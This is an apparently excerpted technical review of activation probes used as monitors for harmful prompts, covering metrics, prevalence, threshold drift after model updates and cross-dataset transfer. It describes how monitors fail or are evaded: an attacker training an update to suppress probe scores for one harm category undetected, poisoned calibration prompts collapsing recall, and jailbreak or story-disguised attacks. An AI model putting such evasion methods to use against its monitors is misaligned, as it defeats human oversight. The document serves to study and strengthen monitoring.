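A probe can do badly on a new dataset for two reasons. It may rank the prompts badly, scoring many harmless ones higher than harmful ones, or it may rank them well but have its threshold in the wrong place for the new data. A developer can fix a misplaced threshold by moving it. If the ranking is bad, the developer needs a better probe, because any threshold will misclassify many prompts.

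The two failures can look identical at a single threshold. Suppose that two probes each score four harmful and four harmless prompts (the scores are invented) and flag everything above 0.5:

| | Scores of harmful prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.000 |
| Probe B | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0.625 |

Both probes catch every harmful prompt and wrongly flag three of the four harmless ones. With the threshold moved to 3.5, probe A makes no errors, while probe B misses two harmful prompts and still flags two harmless ones. AUROC measures only how well each probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, so it distinguishes the two probes but doesn't show that probe A flagged 75% of harmless prompts at the original threshold. A tester needs the recall and false rejection rate at the threshold in use to see that.

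Oldfield and colleagues report detection and false-positive rates for ToxicChat, but no AUROC. At their threshold of 0.5, the linear probe on Gemma 3 27B caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones. Those rates are compatible with any AUROC from 0.69 to 0.97. The published figures are therefore not enough to determine whether the probe ranks ToxicChat's prompts poorly or only needs a new threshold.

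### How prevalence changes precision

Precision depends on how common harmful prompts are, as well as on the monitor's two rates. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false rejection rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The numerator is the share of all prompts that are harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. ToxicChat's test set has a prevalence of 7.2%, so the linear probe's precision there is

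$$\frac{0.072 \times 0.787}{0.072 \times 0.787 + 0.928 \times 0.125} \approx 0.328$$

About two in three flags are false alarms. The next table keeps the probe's two rates fixed and changes only the prevalence. The last column gives the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy without any flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 82 | 83.1% | 50.0% |
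| 7.2% (ToxicChat) | 32.8% | 46.3 | 86.8% | 92.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.2 | 87.5% | 99.9% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, accuracy rises slightly while precision falls sharply. On ToxicChat itself, the probe's accuracy is six percentage points lower than that of a monitor that never flags anything.

The bottom row is probably the closest to a general-purpose chatbot, where most prompts are harmless. In a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, the probe would catch 787 and raise about 125,000 false alarms. It would need a false rejection rate of about 0.08% at the same recall for half of its flags to be right. With its actual rate of 12.5%, the probe could still serve as the first stage of a cascade, but it couldn't reasonably block users by itself.

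This calculation assumes that the probe's recall and false rejection rate stay the same on other traffic, which they may not. The false rejection rate depends on which harmless prompts people send. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, for example, harmless prompts that sounded harmful caused far more false alarms than ordinary instructions did.

Prevalence also makes F1 unreliable for comparing results across datasets. Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe gets an F1 of 66.3 on OpenAI-Moderation, 20 points higher than on ToxicChat, because harmful texts are more common in OpenAI-Moderation. Its recall there is only slightly higher, at 85.4%, and it wrongly flags 32.6% of harmless texts, more than two and a half times the rate on ToxicChat. At ToxicChat's prevalence, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of 28.

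Prevalence can also change the size of one probe's lead over another. On ToxicChat, the polynomial probe has a recall of 82.2% and a false rejection rate of 8.0%, and it beats the linear probe by 11.4 points of F1. If half of the prompts were toxic and both probes kept the same rates, the lead would be about four points. Both leads are valid, but they give different impressions of how much the extra weights help.

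A change in prevalence can also make a threshold too low or too high. Suppose half of a probe's training prompts were harmful and its probabilities were accurate on that mix. A prompt that scored 0.5 would then be as likely to be harmful as harmless. If the probe moved to data with ToxicChat's prevalence and nothing else changed, a prompt with that score would be harmful only about 7% of the time. A developer who wanted to flag only prompts that were more likely harmful than harmless would have to raise the threshold to about 0.93. Oldfield and colleagues kept theirs at 0.5, so a threshold that was too low for the data could explain some of the low precision that they attribute mainly to conflicting labelling rules.

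HarmBench has the opposite problem, since it contains no harmless prompts. Precision is therefore automatically 100%, and the linear probe's F1 of 99.5 depends only on its recall of 99%. Oldfield and colleagues caution that F1 is less meaningful on such a set, and they mark the false rejection rate as undefined. At the same threshold, the probe wrongly flagged one in eight harmless prompts in ToxicChat and one in three harmless texts in OpenAI-Moderation.

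### Two scores called F1

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores on the safe and unsafe classes, and almost any monitor gets a high F1 on the safe class when a dataset is mostly safe, as ToxicChat is. A monitor that never flagged anything would get 96 on the safe class and 0 on the unsafe class, for a macro-F1 of 48.

Liu and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 80.4 on ToxicChat for Llama-Guard-3-1B, the LLM-based monitor that they fine-tuned on WildGuardMix. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, so a high score on one can hide a much lower score on the other. For example, a monitor with 51.4% precision and 86.7% recall would get this macro-F1 by scoring 96.2 on the safe class and 64.5 on the unsafe class. It would catch about 317 toxic prompts and raise about 300 false alarms, so almost half of its flags would be wrong. Other combinations of precision and recall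 can give the same macro-F1, but the unsafe-class F1 stays between about 63 and 65 for any recall between 60% and 95%.

The choice between macro-F1 and unsafe-class F1 matters most when comparing papers, because Oldfield and colleagues report unsafe-class F1. With WildGuardMix as the source dataset, D²-TimeAttn appears to beat their polynomial probe on ToxicChat by almost 18 points (75.3 to 57.7), but the lead disappears when both are scored by macro-F1.

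Liu and colleagues also report accuracy, which is 90.6% for D²-TimeAttn in this test. Accuracy and macro-F1 together are enough to estimate recall and the false rejection rate. D²-TimeAttn's recall is about 83% and its false rejection rate about 9%, compared with 82% and 8% for the polynomial probe. These are estimates from averages over three training runs, and the two monitors use different LLMs. Publishing recall, the false rejection rate and the prevalence would let readers calculate either version of F1.

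An overall score also averages over kinds of harm, so it can hide a large difference on the kind a company worries about most, such as privacy. On WildGuardMix's official test, the polynomial probe's F1 was only 1.6 points higher than the linear probe's, but its accuracy was almost ten points higher on prompts about private information and on those about social stereotypes.

### Recall at a low false rejection rate

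AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, but it is also an average. It equals the average recall over all false rejection rates from 0% to 100%. If a chatbot company can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of harmless prompts, only the first hundredth of that range matters to it, and that part can contribute at most 0.01 to AUROC. A probe could catch no harmful prompts until it flagged 1% of harmless ones and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

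A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful prompts when its threshold is set to flag few harmless ones. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a linear probe on Mistral-7B v0.1, an open model, using prompts from Nvidia's Aegis 2.0. The probe had an AUROC of 0.917, but with a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 39.6% of the harmful ones. On WildGuardMix, a probe for the same model had an AUROC of 0.970 and caught 71.3%. A gap of about five points in AUROC thus accompanied a gap of more than 30 points in recall.

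Recall at a fixed low false rejection rate is therefore a better guide to how a probe would perform in a product, but measuring it requires many harmless test prompts. With 1,000, a threshold set at a 1% false rejection rate depends on the ten or so highest-scoring prompts, and sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. With XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, only two or three would score above the threshold. Shire and Kim dealt with this by randomly splitting their harmless prompts 1,000 times, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it, and averaging the results.

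Recall at a 1% false rejection rate can still hide a misplaced threshold. Researchers usually choose the threshold using the test set's own harmless prompts, so the false rejection rate on that set is 1% by construction. A deployed monitor uses a threshold chosen before the new data arrive, so its false rejection rate on those data may differ from 1%.

### Frozen probes after model updates

Shire and Kim studied how a probe's threshold performs after the developer updates the monitored LLM but not the probe. They trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, using activations averaged over tokens. They set each threshold to flag 1% of a stored set of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe weights and threshold to the updated model's activations. The test prompts stayed the same, so conflicting labels or unfamiliar topics can't explain any change in the results.

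Shire and Kim tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, which makes 18 tests. The tests fall into two groups of nine. Most in the first group compare a base model with the version its developer trained to follow instructions. Most in the second group cover updates to models that already followed instructions. Shire and Kim count a threshold as failed if the false rejection rate at least doubles or falls to half or less.

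In the first group, the false rejection rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests. In the second, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in each of the 18 tests. The table shows five of them, with recall measured at the old threshold.

| Update | Dataset | AUROC | False rejection rate multiplied by | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 0.917 → 0.911 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% |
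| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 0.920 → 0.921 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis 2.0 | 0.916 → 0.916 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.978 → 0.973 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | WildGuardMix | 0.986 → 0.986 | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% |

In the first row, the false rejection rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple of 17.4 is the average of the ratios from the 1,000 random divisions, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) Recall doubled at the same time, so anyone who tracked only recall would think the update had improved the probe.

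The fourth row shows a more dangerous case. The probe flagged less and its recall fell by half, but AUROC dropped by less than half a point. A company that tracked complaints from wrongly blocked users would have seen only an improvement.

AUROC stays the same in these cases because the update moves harmful and harmless scores together. If every score rises by the same amount, the order of the prompts doesn't change, but more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold. When harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising all scores by 1.3 standard deviations increases the share of harmless prompts flagged to about 15%, which is roughly what happened with Mistral.

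Shire and Kim tested whether this explanation accounts for the measured changes. They took each harmless prompt's old score $x$ and adjusted it to match the average and spread of the scores after the update:

$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the average and standard deviation before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are those after it. In the second group, the adjusted scores gave the change in the false rejection rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. The rate itself changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 22 combinations, and the adjusted scores were that accurate in 17 of them. Adjusting the average alone was that accurate in nine of the 22, so the change in standard deviation matters as well. The calculation uses scores from after the update, so it explains the change but can't predict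 it.

The count of eight failures in nine depends on cut-offs for doubling and halving that Shire and Kim chose after they had seen the first scores. Three of the eight are borderline, because the rate rose by a factor of only 2.1 to 2.4 and the range of results over the random divisions included values below two. The other five are clear failures. With a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, the rate doubled in five of the 18 tests and more than halved in one.

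The experiment can't show that turning a base model into a chat model makes thresholds fail, or that later updates are mostly safe, because the groups differ in other ways. In the first group, Shire and Kim fed every model the raw prompt, even models that expect a chat format, while in the second they used the chat format for the instruction-tuned models. They also did not choose the first group's updates by a fixed rule. An anonymous paper they cite makes the conclusion more plausible. It also found stable rankings and drifting thresholds in other models, with smaller drift when the starting model had already been trained for chat.

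In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the Mistral base model themselves. Training on general instructions raised the false rejection rate to at most 1.6 times its target at the worst layer, while training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, raised it to as much as 21 times the target. Safety training may therefore increase a monitor's false alarms, but each dataset had only one training run, so the exact increases may not replicate.

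### What a new threshold restores

Shire and Kim tested a repair that needs no new labels. The developer runs 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resets the probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of them. In all nine tests of the first group, this brought the average false rejection rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

Resetting the threshold to a 1% false rejection rate left recall between 35.1% and 72.1%. The lowest figure was for the Mistral base-to-instruct update on Aegis 2.0, where recall had been 39.6% before the update and 79.1% at the drifted threshold. The probe reached 79.1% only because it was also flagging 15% of harmless prompts. Resetting the threshold corrected the problem the update caused, but the probe was already weak at a 1% false rejection rate. Raising recall at that rate would require the probe to score more harmful prompts above nearly all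 harmless ones.

These figures don't cover the update to Mistral-7B-Instruct that halved recall. The probe's AUROC was still 0.973 after the update, so a lower threshold would probably recover much of the loss.

The stored prompts must resemble the harmless prompts that the threshold was meant for and include no harmful ones. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that the probe scored highly, recall after the reset fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%. The rule allows ten prompts in 1,000 to score above the threshold. The planted prompts made up all ten, which pushed the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt in the set.

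A developer also needs to know when the threshold should be reset. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* treats a monitor as stale if its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or falls below 0.70. By that standard, none of the 18 probes was stale. Shire and Kim also applied the rule at many layers of the first group's models, and it detected 1.9% of the cases where the false rejection rate had doubled or halved. Another check counts how many stored harmless prompts the old threshold flags after the update. It detected 93.6% of those cases and correctly cleared 88.6% of the cases without such a change.

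Harmless prompts can't show whether the probe has stopped detecting one kind of harm. Shire and Kim imitated an attacker who controls the update and trains the model to lower the probe's scores for a single category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts cut recall by at least ten points without triggering either the AUROC rule or a check based on the harmless prompts' scores. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed all three drops. Shire and Kim designed this last check after seeing the attack's results, and they didn't test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

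## What training data and probe design do for transfer

Improving a probe that ranks unfamiliar prompts poorly requires changing its training data, its design or the underlying LLM. Some recent studies report probes that rank well on data from new sources, and collectively these studies varied all three.

### Training on synthetic conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes entirely on text written by GPT-4o and tested them on six existing datasets. Their attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on those datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic text.

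The probes detect high-stakes interactions, where the LLM's output could have serious real-world consequences. These are not the same as harmful requests. A nurse's question about a drug dose is high-stakes, but the assistant should answer it, while a request for a racist joke is harmful but may be low-stakes. One of the six datasets, Aya Redteaming, consists of prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour, and about half of the 1,513 prompts in the test set are labelled low-stakes. A probe that did this task perfectly could flag the nurse's question and not the joke, so the 0.916 is evidence that probes can transfer, but not that they can detect harmful requests.

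When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes examples, it used particular words to signal the stakes. They then divided the work into steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same field and with the same kinds of people. In one pair, a class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and another class loses interest in its compost bin.
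2. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote a message that somebody might send, keeping the two messages in a pair as similar as possible. The messages vary in tone, length and style, and are in English, French, German or Hindi.
3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its own confidence. The researchers dropped messages with a rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8.
4. They trained a word-counting classifier and removed messages dominated by the words it relied on most, such as "minor" and "trivial".

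About 8,000 messages remained. The word-counting classifier's accuracy on the training data was 88.9%, so wording probably still revealed many of the labels. The attention probe had learned some of these cues. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency".

GPT-4o also labelled the six test datasets, and the researchers again dropped the ambiguous cases, so the training and test datasets follow the same labelling rule, unlike WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. Real traffic would be harder than this test because it includes ambiguous cases. The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels by rating 20 samples from each dataset themselves.

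| Test dataset | Contents | Average tokens | Human agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | conversations with an assistant, some harmful | 276 | 89% |
| MT Samples | medical reports | 785 | 93% |
| MTS Dialog | conversations between doctors and patients | 328 | 84% |
| ToolACE | synthetic conversations with tool use | 804 | 87% |
| Mental Health | social media posts | 170 | 92% |
| Aya Redteaming | prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 23 | 75% |

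The synthetic training messages average 99 tokens, and the probes were tested on texts both much shorter and much longer than most of them. AUROC was 0.95 on HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. On Mental Health, the probes did worse than almost every LLM-based monitor. Bad labels are an unlikely cause, since people agreed with 92% of them. The researchers couldn't explain the result, but they noticed many false alarms on very short posts without context, such as "What's the schedule?".

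They compared six probe designs on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The three best designs use every token. One takes the plain mean, one is an attention probe, and the third, called softmax, weights each token by its own score:

$$s = \sum_t a_t s_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{s_t/5}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/5}}$$

A token that scores 10 points higher than another therefore gets about 7.4 times its weight. The other designs use only the highest token score, the highest average over 40 consecutive tokens, or the last token's score. The last-token probe consistently performed poorly, and the attention probe only slightly outperformed the plain mean.

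Large LLM-based monitors performed better than the probes. The paper gives two different averages for a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, 0.929 and 0.970, both higher than the probe's 0.916. The probes beat the monitors with about a billion parameters. At a 1% false rejection rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best LLM-based monitor caught 55%, so neither would be good enough to block users by itself.

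For the four datasets with separate development data, the researchers also continued training the probes on a few labelled examples from the target dataset. As few as 32 examples helped, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Even with 256 target examples, probes first trained on the synthetic data beat probes trained only on target examples. The LLM-based monitors didn't get the same extra training, so it is unclear which kind of monitor gains more from it.

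### Long prompts and disguised attacks on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues studied requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data included short attacks, attacks spread over several turns, ordinary traffic, and legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. They tested the probes on three further kinds of input that weren't in the training data:

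- coding prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens, some with an attack request inserted before, between or after the code repositories that fill the prompt
- attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks
- attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

The thresholds were set on short prompts only, so the results include any errors from applying those thresholds to the new data. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor missed and the share of long harmless prompts it flagged.

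| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
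| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

A probe that takes a plain mean over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage, and it missed nearly every long attack. An attention probe can give the harmful tokens more weight, but its weights add up to one, so enough harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones. A probe that takes the highest moving average avoids this, but it flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

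The MultiMax probe passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives $y_t$, and replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_t\,(v_k \cdot y_t)$$

For each of the $H$ vectors $v_k$, the probe uses only the highest-scoring token. Harmless text therefore can't dilute a high score, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the probe would flag 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens. A MultiMax probe with 20 vectors instead of the usual 10 flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

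The rolling attention probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$. The formula shows one pair of learned vectors, but the probe uses ten pairs. Text outside the window can't dilute the score, and a single odd token has less influence than in MultiMax. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search about 2,500 designs. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at a design similar to MultiMax, which missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts.

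Changing the training data could also solve the length problem. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut its misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, though training cost 22 times as much. The new data helped less with other kinds of attack. Misses on story attacks fell from 43.4% to 35.5%, and misses on known jailbreaks rose slightly.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and diverse training data to generalise broadly. Their evidence for design is strong, but their main results include only one comparison that changes the training data while keeping the design the same. The results don't show, for example, how much the multi-turn conversations in the training data contributed. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks even though it was trained on such conversations.

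Attention probes did very well in separate experiments on public datasets, where training and test data came from the same distribution. A developer who relied on such tests could therefore have chosen this design, which missed 88% of long attacks.

### More labels and larger models

Wu and Wei asked how much a probe improves with more labels or a larger LLM. They trained probes on 20 base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from five families, and used between 32 and a million labels for each.

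Their six new datasets consist of minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, one pair in the general harm dataset consists of a question about which home printer produces passable twenty-pound notes and the same question about stage money. Another dataset puts such pairs inside jailbreaks, and a third puts them inside emails and other documents that an AI agent might read. A policy dataset shows the same content with a rule that it breaks and one that it doesn't. Of the last two, one contains true and false statements, and the other contains replies in which an assistant agrees with a user's true or false claim. Because both texts in a pair share their source and most of their wording, a probe can't reliably tell them apart by recognising a dataset's style.

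Wu and Wei measure error as $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, so 0.5 is chance level and 0 is a perfect ranking. They derived their formulas from the true and false statements, using seven Qwen2.5 models and the probe design of Cunningham and colleagues, which reads every layer at every token. With a million labels, the error depends on the number of parameters $N$, in billions:

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

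Doubling the size of the LLM therefore lowers the error by about 14%. With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between chance and this floor:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{3{,}400}{3{,}400 + D\sqrt{N}}$$

$D$ is the number of labels. The fraction is how much of the distance from chance to the floor remains. It equals 1 with no labels and approaches 0 as labels accumulate, and it shrinks faster for larger models because of the $\sqrt{N}$.

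Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels:

$$E(7) = 0.15 \times 7^{-0.22} \approx 0.098$$

$$E(7,\ 10{,}000) \approx 0.098 + 0.402 \times \frac{3{,}400}{3{,}400 + 10{,}000\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.144$$

The predicted AUROC is therefore about 0.856. To reduce the error to 0.13, the developer could collect about 14,800 labels for the same model, or 7,300 for a model with 14 billion parameters. Wu and Wei compared these options using formulas fitted only to models with up to 7 billion parameters, and got 14,900 and 7,230 labels. They estimate cost by multiplying parameters by labels, which makes the larger model about 5% cheaper, and their measurements confirmed that it was cheaper.

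A 5% difference is a weak basis for such a decision because the formula's typical error is 0.03, about twice the improvement the developer wants. Wu and Wei also tested 45 cases where one option cost at least twice as much as the other, and choosing by formula gave the cheaper one in 73% of them. A company can also rarely choose its LLM to suit a probe.

The constants vary between model families. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3, and the 3,400 becomes 400 in Qwen3.5. To predict a larger model's error, a developer therefore has to fit the formulas to smaller models of the same family. Wu and Wei did this for three families and predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

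The best probe design also depends on the number of labels. On Qwen2.5-32B, a linear probe on the last token did better with few labels, and the all-layer probe overtook it at about 9,100. The formulas, fitted on smaller models, had predicted 9,300. (The last-token probe needs an extra constant in the second formula because it improves more gradually.)

Wu and Wei tested the laws only within each dataset, using 36,000 test examples from the dataset each probe was trained on. For the true and false statements, the test set covers relations absent from the training data, such as who somebody is married to. Each relation has its own sentence template, so the templates are also new, but the facts still come from the same source. A million labels could therefore bring a probe close to its error floor on one dataset but hardly change its error on ToxicChat. A law for transfer would probably need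 a different floor for each pair of training and test datasets, and nobody has measured those floors.

### Moving a probe to a different LLM

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos moved probes between LLMs from different developers. An ordinary probe can't make this move because each LLM arranges its activations in its own way. Bakker and Louizos instead describe a text by how it relates to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors:

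$$r_i(x) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

Here $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one vector, $a_i$ is an anchor, and $r_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the LLM. A developer can train a probe on the angles from one LLM and apply it to those from another, after running the anchors through the second LLM once.

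For their safety test, Bakker and Louizos took 1,000 prompts each from BeaverTails and ToxicChat and had six LLMs answer them. Llama-Guard-3-8B labelled each prompt-answer pair as safe or unsafe. The table gives AUROC as a percentage. For the last column, they used no labels from the new LLM when choosing which LLM's probe to transfer to it.

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, same LLM | Anchored probe, same LLM | Anchored probe, new LLM |
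|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| ToxicChat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 83.6 |

Describing texts by their angles lowers scores by one or two points, and moving the probe lowers them by another 8.5 points on BeaverTails and 3.9 on ToxicChat. The moved probe's score of 86.4 on BeaverTails has a standard error of 4.6, so the loss there could be considerably smaller or larger. The moved probes keep 81% of the anchored probes' advantage over chance on BeaverTails and 90% on ToxicChat.

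Bakker and Louizos also tested transfer between BeaverTails and ToxicChat, both within one LLM and from one LLM to another. They report that anchored probes can transfer to related datasets, but that success depends on the task and the new LLM. A transfer can fail even when a newly trained probe would work well. Both datasets were labelled by Llama Guard instead of their original annotators, so the test shows how well probes work on different prompts and answers, but not whether they would match ToxicChat's own labels.

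### Following the score while a model reasons

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used the prompt and the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before answering to predict whether its final answer would be harmful. A static probe gives one score for the whole text. They also computed the probe's score after every token and trained a second classifier on features of the resulting curve, called a trajectory, such as its average, trend and peaks.

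The static probe trained on WildGuardMix. The table shows AUROC, as a percentage, on Nvidia's Aegis dataset.

| LLM | Static probe | Trajectory classifier trained on WildGuardMix | Trajectory classifier trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 73.4 | 81.6 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5 | 86.3 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.9 | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.6 | 81.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.0 | 78.6 | 90.0 |
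| Gemma-4-12B | 30.7 | 80.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.2 | 83.5 | 90.7 |

Aegis is an unseen dataset only in the first two columns of scores. Between those two columns, the trajectory classifier gains 15.7 points on average, mostly because of the two Gemma models. The average gain for the other five models is 4.7 points, and the score for Qwen3-4B falls slightly.

The static probe on Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 30.7, which is worse than chance, and ranked the harmful case lower in 69% of pairs. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC to 69.3. The trajectory classifier reached 80.2 without any Aegis labels, so the curve contained useful information that the single score had lost. On WildGuardMix's own test, probes of the same general design scored between 81 and 96 for this LLM, depending on the form of the training data, and a developer could not have foreseen the static probe's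 failure from those scores.

Training the trajectory classifier on Aegis raised the average by another 8.1 points, although the underlying probe was still trained on WildGuardMix. As in the high-stakes experiments, labelled data from the target dataset helped even when the probe was trained on other data.

### Gains from data, the model and the probe

The effect of the LLM is clearest when the training data and probe design stay the same. McKenzie and colleagues repeated their experiment on smaller models and got an average AUROC of 0.887 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 with Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B. The error fell by about a quarter from the smallest model to the largest. The formula that Wu and Wei fitted to Qwen2.5 would predict a 38% fall for the same increase in size. The tasks and models differ too much for a proper comparison, but a larger LLM also appears to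 help across datasets, though perhaps less than it does within one.

Probe design matters most when the new data differ from the training data in length or in where the harmful content appears. Kramár and colleagues combined all their test errors into one weighted score. A typical training run scored 0.025 with the best design and 0.064 with the plain linear probe. Picking the best of 100 training runs usually lowered the score by only about 0.003. Design tends to help less on short prompts, where D²-Monitor, for example, led other probes by a few points under transfer.

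Reading only the last token is riskier than pooling across tokens. In WildGuardMix tests by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, last-token probes averaged an AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 91.3% for average pooling and 92.5% for max pooling. This makes it more likely that last-token activations contributed to the very low recall Wang and colleagues found. Last-token activations can't fully explain that recall, though, because Wu and Wei's last-token probes worked well when they had enough labels and the training pairs shared their wording.

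The largest improvements came from training data that resembled the target, such as the long prompts for Gemini. A better probe design can replace such data if the developer knows what will change and can design the probe to handle it, as with a short attack in a long prompt. No pooling method can supply information missing from the training data, such as which requests a new group of annotators would consider toxic.

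None of these studies tested that last case. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data for the high-stakes probes, and Llama Guard did so for the anchored probes. Google's security experts curated and labelled its short attacks for both training and testing. The test labels for the trajectories came from WildGuard, a classifier trained on WildGuardMix, as the probes were. The good results therefore come from tests where the training and test data follow much the same labelling rule.

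## Parameter count as a measure of monitor cost

Some of the probes that transfer better than a linear probe also have many more weights, so a developer has to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra weights. Papers on probes often measure cost by parameter footprint, the number of trained weights that a monitor adds to the system. Liu and colleagues plot average weights per prompt against F1 to argue that D²-Monitor offers the best trade-off, and Oldfield and colleagues match competing probes by number of weights.

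### Counting the weights

LLaDA-8B-Instruct has activation vectors with 4,096 entries, so its linear probe has 4,097 weights, including the constant. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units has 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 weights in its first layer and a few hundred more after that, about 1.05 million in total.

A probe's parameter count depends on the width of the LLM's activation vectors, not on the LLM's size. LLaDA-2.0-mini has 16 billion parameters, twice as many as LLaDA-8B-Instruct, but its vectors are half as wide, so the same MLP probe has only 0.52 million weights on the larger model.

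A polynomial probe could easily have far more. On Gemma 3 27B, with a width of 5,376, one weight for every ordered pair of entries would mean 28.9 million weights, and a full fifth-order term would need about 4.5 × 10¹⁸. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by building each term from 64 learned directions, a number called the rank:

$$s = b + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot z)^k$$

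Each order $k$ has 64 directions $u_{k,r}$ with 5,376 weights each, and 64 coefficients $\lambda_{k,r}$. The linear part has 5,377 weights, and there are four higher orders, so the total is

$$5{,}377 + 4 \times (64 \times 5{,}376 + 64) = 1{,}381{,}889$$

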